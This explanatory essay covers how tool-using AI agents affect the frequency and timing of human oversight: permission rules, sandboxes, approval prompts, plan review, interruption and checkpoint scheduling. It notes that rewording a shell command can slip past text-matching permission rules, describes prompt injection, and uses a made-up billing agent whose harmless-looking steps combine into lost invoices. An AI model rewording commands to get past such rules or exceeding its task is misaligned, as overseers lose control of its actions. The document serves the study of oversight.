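# How tool-using AI agents change the frequency and timing of human oversight

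## Where people can step into an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using tools over several steps. It is built around a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, and its tools may let it run commands, change files, browse websites, send email or update business records. Each use of a tool is called a tool call, or an action when the focus is on its effect on the world. A person who asks a chatbot a question can read the one answer it gives, but a single instruction to an agent may set off several hundred actions, most of them trivial and a few possibly important, so the person has to decide which ones to look at and when.

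Agents are getting better at working out what their users want, which can make some checks unnecessary. They are also getting access to more tools, which adds to the actions that somebody might want to check. Their combined effect on oversight depends on where a person can step in and what question they must answer there.

### The agent loop and its limits

An agent works in a loop. The user gives an instruction, and the model settles on a plan (sometimes written out, often not). The model then makes a tool call, the surrounding software returns the result, and the model uses it to choose the next step. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete, the model needs something from the user, or the user stops it. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the loop into three phases (gathering context, taking action, and verifying results) and says the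 user can interrupt at any point.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that this loop is much easier to draw than to check. The model has to choose the right subgoal, detect when a result is incomplete or hostile, and stop for the right reason. They also distinguish the model from what they call the harness, the software around it that supplies the tools, handles credentials and imposes limits. A stronger model may choose better actions, but it can still take only those the harness allows.

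A harness can confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment that determines which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. If the agent breaks a copy of some code inside a sandbox, the user can throw the copy away. A permission rule settles in advance whether a given kind of tool call may run. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a rule can allow a call, deny it, or make the software ask the user. The software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Because the software enforces these rules rather than the model, an instruction in the prompt cannot override them, though it may change what the model attempts.

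People combine permission rules with sandboxes because a rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, so the same command written another way can get past it. A sandbox limits what an action can touch, however the agent wrote the command. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the permission settings control whether the agent asks, while the sandbox controls how far an action can reach once it runs.

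### What developers do at each point

Most writing on the oversight of agents is conceptual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is an early attempt to find out what people actually do. The three Microsoft researchers held one-hour video interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All 17 used coding agents for work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The researchers identified four forms of oversight work from the transcripts: setting controls in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing its work once it has finished.

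The study is better evidence that these forms exist than of how common they are. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the authors' own company, which sells GitHub Copilot, and 15 used Copilot. The interviewers asked separately about the time before, during and after a run, and they acknowledge that the sequence partly reflects their questions. Most participants worked at well-resourced firms, and for production code they usually gave agents small tasks that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Agents have since taken on much longer work. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites one coding run of 25 hours.

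People can first step in before they give the agent any instruction, when they set its permissions. One engineering manager in the interviews kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others maintained a file of standing instructions, and some accepted the defaults. A single decision at this stage covers every later action, which saves effort, but it only helps with failures that somebody foresaw.

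In plan review, the next opportunity to step in, a person checks the agent's proposed approach before it starts work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and explore, but in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user can also send the plan back, or approve it and still ask to see each edit. The interviewed developers put effort into planning because it saved them repairs later. They split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and one wrote the few crucial lines himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. Several then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, although the agent may not have followed it.

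Joint planning also includes clarification questions, in which the agent asks what the user wants. These can come up at the start or halfway through. The developers found it hard to know in advance how much they had to spell out. The agent may miss requirements that seem obvious to an experienced programmer, such as that the code should be secure or easy to maintain.

While an agent is working, its software may show an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. A typical prompt in Claude Code displays the command with a short description and offers "yes", "no", and usually a "yes" that also turns off prompts for similar commands. Approval prompts fit awkwardly into the four forms because settings made in advance determine which actions trigger a prompt, but someone has to be present to answer it.

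A person can also interrupt an agent while it is working, either to stop it or to redirect it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found little live monitoring. They suspect this is because tasks were short, since a run of under a minute leaves hardly anything to watch. Those who did step in often relied on rough cues, such as a run taking oddly long. Redirecting the agent did not always work, and one developer said he had to stop it, rewrite his prompt and start again.

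Participants most often discussed after-the-fact review, which means checking results or logs once the agent has acted. They read through the changed lines, ran tests, or had another model look at the output. Code they had not written took longer to understand, and each time the agent made a correction, they had to reread the whole change in case it had altered something else. So they took shortcuts, accepting code because it passed tests or skimming it instead of reading it. How much they took on trust depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

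### Frequency and timing

Frequency and timing describe any arrangement of these points. Frequency is the number of human reviews per action or per hour of agent work. If an agent becomes three times faster and nothing else changes, the number of reviews per action stays the same, but the person has to answer three times as many per hour.

The timing of a review is whether it comes before, during or after an action's effect, regardless of where it falls in the agent's run. An approval prompt appears in the middle of a run but before the action takes effect. A developer who reads a code change after the agent has finished, but before anyone deploys it, is reviewing it after the edit but before it affects customers. Fewer reviews need not mean later ones. For example, replacing a hundred approval prompts with one review of the plan makes oversight less frequent but moves human judgement earlier.

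### "What do you want?" and "May I do this?"

A clarification question and an approval prompt both make the agent wait for a person. Luo and Leon-Garcia include both in their definition of a human checkpoint, which is a pause for permission, clarification or other input. That definition is sensible for designing software, but the two kinds of answer affect the agent differently. A clarification tells the agent what outcome the user wants and affects everything it does afterwards, while an approval covers one action, or one class of actions, and leaves the goal unchanged. A user can approve a harmless command that serves the wrong goal, or agree with the agent's goal but refuse the action it proposes. Anthropic's *User input* lists a tool that needs approval and a question from the agent as separate events in the company's toolkit for building agents, so developers can handle them differently.

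The same line runs through a scheme of five user roles that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator plans and carries out the work together with the agent.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
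- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Their running example is an agent that writes a research report. The agent might ask a user acting as consultant what the report should achieve, while for a user acting as approver it picks a format and asks for confirmation. Feng and colleagues treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability and tools, so a very capable agent with many tools can still have to ask before each step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, has since adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. The levels describe the user's role but not how often the user has to act, so an approver may see three prompts in a day or three hundred.

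*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped itself in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, had its model Claude classify the reasons. The agent stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval or confirmation in only 11%. On these figures, questions about what the user wanted outnumbered requests for permission by about four to one. This comparison is loose because it covers only stops that the agent initiated, not prompts that a permission rule forced.

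A clearer understanding of what the user wants can remove both kinds of stop. Users read approval prompts partly because they are unsure whether the agent understood the task. If the user has settled on a goal and the agent understands it, fewer of the agent's proposed actions will need correcting, and it won't propose some of them at all. Other reasons for a prompt remain. The agent may understand the user but be wrong about what a command does, or the user may have no authority over the records involved.

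Giving an agent more tools tends to increase the need for human approval, at least at first. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which widens the range of situations in which an agent may need approval even if the task stays the same. As prompts accumulate, people look for ways to avoid answering each one, such as saving a rule that allows a whole class of commands, switching to automatic approval, or handing the decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. One reason is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts.

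Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran it on full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Among businesses that build on Claude directly, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But experience and complexity are only proxies for the number of tools. The involvement figures are Claude's own estimates, which Anthropic regards as upper bounds. And because Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, some users may have just been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

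Recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in a mode where an automated reviewer replaces routine approval prompts. According to Anthropic, this mode also nudges the agent to carry on without asking clarifying questions. A user who wanted fewer requests for permission may therefore also get fewer questions about the goal.

### An invented example: duplicate invoices

In an invented example, a company tells an agent to stop its billing system from sending duplicate invoices, and the agent takes 200 actions. Of these, 150 only read files or records, and 35 are edits and tests inside the sandbox. Another 12 cross the sandbox's boundary in ways the company can reverse, such as changing a setting in a shared test system. The last three also cross the boundary but are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects at reasonable cost. In these, the agent deploys the new code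 (which starts billing real customers), deletes records that it takes for duplicates, and emails the affected customers.

| What people review | Human stops | Stops per 100 actions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 100 | Before each effect |
| Boundary crossings only | 15 | 7.5 | Before any effect outside the sandbox |
| The plan and the irreversible actions | 4 | 2 | Before the work starts, then before each irreversible effect |
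| The final result only | 1 | 0.5 | After every effect, including the emails |

The drop from 200 stops to 15 gives up less oversight than it seems to. Claude Code already runs many read-only commands without asking, and skipping all the reads would bring the count down to 50. The other 35 stops are for edits and tests that stay in the sandbox, where the company can discard them. Going from 15 stops to four gives up more, because 12 changes to other systems now go through unseen, and being able to reverse them helps only if somebody notices that they need reversing. If the only check comes at the end, even an excellent reviewer may be unable to recall the emails.

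"Stop duplicate invoices" is also ambiguous. It could mean preventing new duplicates, or cleaning up the old ones too. If the user says during the plan review that only new duplicates matter, the task no longer includes the deletion and the emails, which were the two riskiest actions and each required permission. The agent then stops twice instead of four times, once for the plan and once for the deployment.

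Suppose instead that the company connects the agent to its payment and customer-relations systems, adding 30 reversible boundary crossings. Someone who approves every crossing now faces 45 prompts instead of 15, and the three irreversible actions are one prompt in 15 instead of one in five. A blanket permission for the new tools would then look attractive. All these counts also depend on sorting the actions correctly beforehand, and Feng and colleagues list reliably identifying consequential actions as an open problem for agents that ask only for sign-off.

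### Three views of where review belongs

One view is that people should review an agent's individual actions during the task, as in Claude Code's manual mode. Zhu and Cai give this view qualified support. They would give an agent more freedom to act only where there is evidence of limited authority, failure detection, safe recovery and well-judged human control.

People can also agree on the goal with the agent, then watch it work and interrupt it. Anthropic argues that oversight depends on people being able to intervene when it matters, and it opposes rules that would require approval of every action. Such rules would burden Anthropic's own products.

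In the remaining position, an automated reviewer judges the agent's actions and people handle the exceptions. Anthropic has also built this into Claude Code, so it supports two of the three positions, and a single session can combine them. Simon Willison, an independent developer, also prefers automated review to constantly asking people for confirmation, but he worries about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

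## The case for human approval during the task

The strongest version of the case for human approval calls for only limited oversight. A person approves consequential actions before they take effect and checks progress at a few checkpoints, set in advance, where the agent must stop. The agent does everything else on its own. Even if agents are usually right, supporters need only believe that some mistakes are much harder to repair than to prevent, and that a person has a fair chance of catching them.

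### What a later check cannot repair

After-the-fact review works only when somebody can undo the mistake it finds, and nobody can unsend the billing agent's emails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for oversight during the run in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Part of their argument is that testing before release can't cover every case, because developers build agents to handle situations nobody has spelled out, and that people who look only at the output miss errors.

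Companies can make more actions reversible. A mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a database can hide deleted records for a month before erasing them. Approval matters less for actions like these, but leaking a document can't be undone this way.

Access to more tools increases the damage an agent can do at each step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for its owner, which could also drain the account. A misread number can then cost someone their savings instead of just causing a spreadsheet error. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), broader tool access also makes it harder in practice for people to monitor, understand and correct agents, so scrutiny weakens as the possible damage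 grows. Sandboxes partly help, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as making agents much easier to oversee. But an agent that pays suppliers must eventually use the real payment system, and supporters of human approval want a person to approve its actions at that point.

Their other reason is responsibility. When an agent deletes the wrong records, somebody has to answer for it, and Feng and colleagues note that accountability gets harder to trace as agents become more autonomous. An approval at least records that a named person allowed a particular action at a particular time. Some laws also require human oversight of high-risk systems. But an approval record is of little use if the person lacked the information, time or authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) say that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools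 they need for it. They also recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from approving the action. Nor does one person's approval give consent on behalf of others the action affects, such as a customer who receives a mistaken bill. Zhu and Cai point out that these people may never have delegated anything to the agent, so they need their own ways to complain and obtain a remedy.

### How small error rates add up

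An agent that rarely gets a single step wrong can still be likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long task. Suppose it gets each step wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent. It would then complete a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and make at least one error the other 63% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, just under 10% of 100-step tasks would contain an error, but so would 63% of 1,000-step tasks.

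The independence assumption matters because the average error rate per step doesn't by itself determine how many tasks fail. Suppose that rate is 1% and each task has 100 steps. If errors always occur together, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the goal, then 1% of tasks go wrong at every step and the other 99% have no errors. If every task instead contains exactly one error, at a different step each time, then all of them are flawed.

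Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since a wrong assumption at step 5 can cause errors in every later step that relies on it. Fewer than 63% of tasks would then contain an error, but those tasks would contain more errors on average. Clustering strengthens the case for checkpoints, because one early review can prevent many errors. However, the calculation also counts errors that the agent would have fixed by itself, and it gives a typo in a log the same weight as a deleted database.

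### Does risk rise with autonomy?

In 2025, Mitchell and three co-authors, all four then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a broader argument. They collected descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They then considered how those benefits and risks change across five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes new code and runs it.

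"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent. It finds that some benefits, such as more help for the user, also grow with autonomy, but it finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. It concludes that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that systems which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

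The paper's table of autonomy levels classes any agent that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, the highest level. Read literally, that includes a coding agent that tests a script in a sandbox. A shopping agent that can access a bank account but can't write code would sit one level lower, although it could do far more harm. Elsewhere the paper restricts full autonomy to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude the sandboxed agent. Its conclusion supports override systems and clear boundaries more directly than it supports approval prompts.

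The best reply is that autonomy is the wrong thing to measure. Zhu and Cai separate three changes that people often group under autonomy: the agent chooses better actions, it gets access to more tools, and the people responsible get better at verifying, containing and reversing what it does. A narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a list of changed lines may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent clicking through someone's account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, likewise says that how autonomy affects safety depends on the actions available and the consequences of error. More human control isn't always safer either, because human bias and error can amplify risks in some cases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

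This reply shows that the premise isn't always true, since an agent with more freedom and fewer tools can be safer than one with less freedom and more tools. But if the tools, the agent's competence and the other safeguards stay the same, removing a competent check before an irreversible action leaves one fewer chance to stop a mistake. That is enough to justify requiring approval for irreversible actions, but it doesn't settle how often a person should check the rest of the work.

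### Finding the best places to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat how often to check as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks: booking travel, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step in the first task and only the final result in the other four.

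Most participants first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. They then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step onwards. Participants reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 trials and the correction stage in 33.

Seven of the eight participants were unhappy with checking only at the end. Six said they still didn't know when to look, even when they could take over at any moment. Checking everything was no better, and one participant said that in that case, "I'd rather do it myself."

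The researchers then built a model that chooses checkpoints so as to minimise the expected time a user needs to get the whole task done correctly. It uses the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time needed for confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

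T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here *c* is the time for one confirmation, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *f* the time to explain the correction, and *r* the time the agent takes to redo one step. The sum covers every step *m* between the two checks where the first error could occur. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, assuming the best choice of later checkpoints. Every check takes time for confirmation. If the work is right, the user continues from *j*, and if it isn't, diagnosis, correction and redoing take more time before the user continues from the last correct step. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. It can omit *f* because each error needs correcting whatever the schedule.

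One of the paper's simulations uses a 16-step image-editing task in which the agent gets each step right 91% of the time. A confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. A user who checks after four steps has a 69% chance of finding all four right. If the first error is at step 3, the user spends 9 seconds inspecting three steps and the agent spends 20 seconds redoing two, then they continue from step 2. Solving the equation for the whole task puts the best checkpoints after steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. The table compares this schedule with the two extremes, leaving out the agent's first pass and the time spent explaining corrections.

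| When the user checks | Checks if nothing goes wrong | Expected time for checks, diagnosis and redoing |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 16 | 196 seconds |
| After every fourth step | 4 | 104 seconds |
| Only at the end | 1 | 187 seconds |

Checking every step and checking only at the end both take almost twice as long as the best schedule. Someone who checks every step spends most of the time confirming work that was already right. If they wait until the end, they have to search a long history and then wait for the agent to redo much of the work.

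The best interval between checks is longer when confirmation takes longer. It is also longer when diagnosing or redoing work is quicker, because errors found late then take less time to fix. The interval can vary within a task. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the model placed more checks around those steps. When they varied the success rate for all 16 steps, it placed a check after nearly every step at rates of 70% or below, but only one check, at the end of the task, at 99%.

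In the model, each step is clearly right or wrong, and a person who checks it will see which. This didn't always hold in the eight-person study, where participants missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials. In two of them, the agent had booked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and it wasn't obvious that this was a mistake. In the other three, participants could see that the Overcooked result was wrong but couldn't find where it had gone wrong.

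### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. The 48 participants, recruited from a university community, each tried both arrangements in shopping, image-editing and Overcooked tasks. The researchers simulated the agent, which let them set its speed and decide where it would make mistakes.

Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Time fell by about 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Participants spent more time on confirmations overall, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because they only had to consider the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference.

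The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late errors. All the paired trials contained an error, and each participant saw only one error-free run, which was not part of the comparison. Extra checks can only add time to a run without errors, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller than 13.54% if many runs had no errors.

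Outperforming a single check at the end is also fairly easy. In a separate simulation, the researchers compared their optimised schedule with checkpoints placed at random, at frequencies ranging from about one per task to one per step. The best random frequency did almost as well as the optimised schedule in all three tasks. Getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than finding their exact positions, which helps developers who can't estimate the reliability of every step.

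### What lower error rates imply

The simulated agents made far more mistakes than late-2026 systems do. The researchers assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step in the three tasks, so only about a third of runs would finish without an error. They derived these rates from earlier runs of real agents, and note that about 90% per step is consistent with benchmarks on which agents completed around 30% of multi-step tasks. Even 30% was an improvement on earlier results. Zhu and Cai report that the best agent in the original study of one web benchmark completed 14% of its tasks, and that later systems improved substantially in their developers' own tests.

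A rough formula shows what better agents mean for the spacing. If the user checks every *L* steps, the confirmations cost *c/L* per step. When errors are rare, an error at rate *e* costs on average about half an interval of diagnosis and redoing, or roughly *eL(d + r)/2* per step. The total is smallest when:

L ≈ √(2c / (e(d + r)))

With the times from the worked example and an error rate of 9%, the formula gives a check about every four steps, which matches the full calculation. At 1% it gives a check every 12 steps, and at 0.1% every 39. Because of the square root, an agent with a tenth of the errors needs checks about a third as often. If each confirmation took four times as long, the spacing would double. The formula probably spaces checks too far apart for reliable agents, because it assumes that a confirmation takes 10 seconds however much work it covers.

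It also counts only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo whatever it got wrong. For an irreversible action, we should compare the time a check takes with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and always catches a mistake. If the agent is wrong 9% of the time, the check is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about two minutes of someone's time. If the agent is wrong 0.1% of the time, the mistake has to waste nearly three hours, and twice that if the reviewer catches only half of the errors. Wrongly deleting a company's billing records could easily cause a greater loss than that. As agents improve, the case for routine checkpoints therefore weakens much faster than the case for approving irreversible actions. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent appears to be.

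### Graded approval

Graded approval sorts actions by whether they can be undone. The agent can read files and records freely. It can also make reversible changes without asking, as long as the software logs them, but it must stop for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly acknowledges that people can't approve each action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

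Read-only and reversible actions can still cause harm. Reading a file changes nothing, but it can expose the agent to hidden instructions or give it confidential data that it later passes on. A reversible change stays reversible only for a while. If the agent changes a price by mistake, the company can restore the old one in seconds, but some customers may already have paid the wrong amount.

The *Singapore Consensus* also proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for common actions but slow for rare ones. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 independent actions without an error, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. An agent that takes three irreversible actions per task would need about 1,000 flawless tasks to reach the stricter standard. Even then, the record would be weak evidence of reliability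 if the people approving those actions had overlooked mistakes, and there is evidence that people often approve without reading.

A harder objection is that individually harmless steps can cause harm in combination. The 2025 paper by Mitchell and her colleagues raises this as a safety risk, and it applies to any scheme that grades one action at a time. Suppose the billing agent loosens the rule for what counts as a duplicate, then saves the list of matches to a shared folder. Both changes are reversible, so neither needs approval. But if another program permanently deletes every record listed in that folder each night, the company loses genuine invoices without anyone having been asked. More tools make this kind of accident harder to foresee, because there are more orders in which an agent can use them. Ten tools can form 90 ordered pairs of different tools, and 40 can form 1,560.

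Some rules can account for what the agent has already done during a run. For instance, the software could require approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read confidential records, or stop the agent when its refunds add up to a set limit, even if each one is small. Such rules catch only the combinations of actions that someone anticipated. Batch review, which Mitchell et al. (2026) recommend among other measures, covers more combinations because a person looks at all the changes together after the agent finishes a logical unit of work. In the billing example, the reviewer would see the looser rule next to the list it produced, and could catch the problem if the review happened before the nightly deletion and the reviewer knew about the other program.

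## The case for agreeing on the goal, then watching and interrupting

If oversight means being able to step in when it matters, the user should be most involved at the start of a task, when a few sentences can rule out the wrong goal, and when something goes wrong. In the billing example, the user would settle which duplicates matter, read the plan, and then watch the agent's progress as it works. This saves a lot of attention, provided that users notice problems in time and can fix them.

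Users seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Part of that gap would exist even if they read everything with equal care, since most prompts are probably for routine commands and there are many reasonable ways to disagree with a plan. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Still, users reject plans often enough that reviewing them clearly affects what the agent does.

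A second Anthropic publication, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used Claude to classify each meaningful decision in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 as the user's or the agent's. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average.

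This fits the idea that people settle the goal and agents do the work, but it doesn't show that people settle the goal first. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 coding sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task upfront but refined their requests as they went. They don't seem to change the goal itself very often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had chosen to log publicly, and classed the user as switching goals midway in no more than about 8% of them. Users and agents therefore seem to agree on the goal gradually, as the user sees what the agent produces. This is a small problem if the agent reports back every minute, but a much larger one if it works alone for an hour.

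### What Anthropic measured

The main evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study, which draws on millions of interactions with Claude in Claude Code and through the API that other businesses build on. The researchers could see only isolated tool calls in the API data, so their findings about run lengths and interruptions come from Claude Code. Privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions, and they relied on Claude to classify the content. They measured time in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

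The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over the period. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth was mostly in the longest 1% of turns.

The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the user base doubled by mid-February and became more varied, or because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Turn length is a rough measure of independence, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

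The longest turns appear to have kept growing. In outside data that run to September 2026, Baumann and colleagues put the 99.9th percentile at almost an hour. Their figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's series, because about 31% of their data come from sources other than Claude Code, and developers who publish their session logs are early adopters.

As users gained experience, they fully auto-approved more sessions, reaching over 40%, but they also interrupted more often. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users have little reason to interrupt because they check actions beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December,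 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Later auto-approval figures are hard to compare with February's. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed as of June 2026, but that figure covers all users and counts only the mode in which a session started. On 14 August, Claude Code began making automated review the default on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams, so a rise in sessions without prompts after that date may just reflect the new default.

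The agent also stopped on its own, more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for both kinds of stop.

| Why the agent stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
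| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These stops matter to the argument because they don't depend on anyone watching. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges, though, that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count. Complex tasks also tend to take more steps, so twice as many questions doesn't necessarily mean more questions per action. The finding may not hold everywhere, since Baumann and colleagues report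 that the agents in their sessions rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

### Does interrupting more mean watching more?

Anthropic infers "some form of active monitoring" from the rise in interruptions. It also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone watches, and that Claude Code's default of manual approval could account for part of the change. The study also can't exclude the possibility that the mix of users changes rather than their habits. People who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product when others gave up, and they may have interrupted more from the beginning.

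Anthropic plots auto-approval and interruptions separately against user experience, so the two trends may not describe the same sessions. If a little over 40% of experienced users' sessions ran on full auto-approval, most of the interruptions could have come from the other sessions. Some interruptions probably also replace refusals. A user who gets an approval prompt can stop an action by saying no, but a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. The interruption rate would then rise without people correcting the agent any more often.

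It is also hard to say what a good interruption rate would be. Anthropic treats more interruptions among experienced customers as attentive supervision, and fewer interventions among its own staff as progress. Both could be right, because the first figure compares users with each other and the second follows one company as its agent improved. But neither figure includes how often the agent needed correcting, so a low interruption rate could mean that a careful user had little to correct or that an inattentive one missed the agent's mistakes.

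The evidence is a little clearer on what people do when they intervene. If the 32% in the table also held for experienced users, they would interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Most correction seems to happen once the agent has stopped. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back on finished work in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting what it had done or reporting that something had failed. When a turn lasts 45 seconds, the median, users lose almost nothing by waiting for the agent to finish. If they wait until the end of an hour-long turn, they are reviewing the work after the fact, and the agent may have built a great deal on its mistake.

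Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how they supervised them, in a survey run in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The sample came from social media and a paid survey platform, so it isn't representative. Respondents said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. Someone who has agreed on a goal would watch for these faults of direction and scope. A dangerous command that serves the right goal looks much more like progress, and the answers don't suggest that people watching the agent would spot it.

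A user who notices a problem still has to fix it. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. Most checked the agent's work only after it finished, while others followed the intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. Interviewees complained that interrupting was crude. If they let the agent carry on, the error could spread, and if they restarted it, they lost the good work too. The researchers built VibeTrace, which lets a user go back to one step of a run, correct it and continue from there. That would make interruption much more useful inside a sandbox, but it wouldn't help with irreversible actions.

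The user's knowledge also matters. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, sessions that ran into errors or failed tests ended in verified success 15% of the time for users whom Claude rated as experts at the task and 4% of the time for those it rated as novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work and its estimated value, but not for every possible difference between the groups. A rule that people should step in when trouble arises therefore protects them less when they use an agent for work they couldn't do themselves, which is one of the main reasons to use one.

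### One person, several agents

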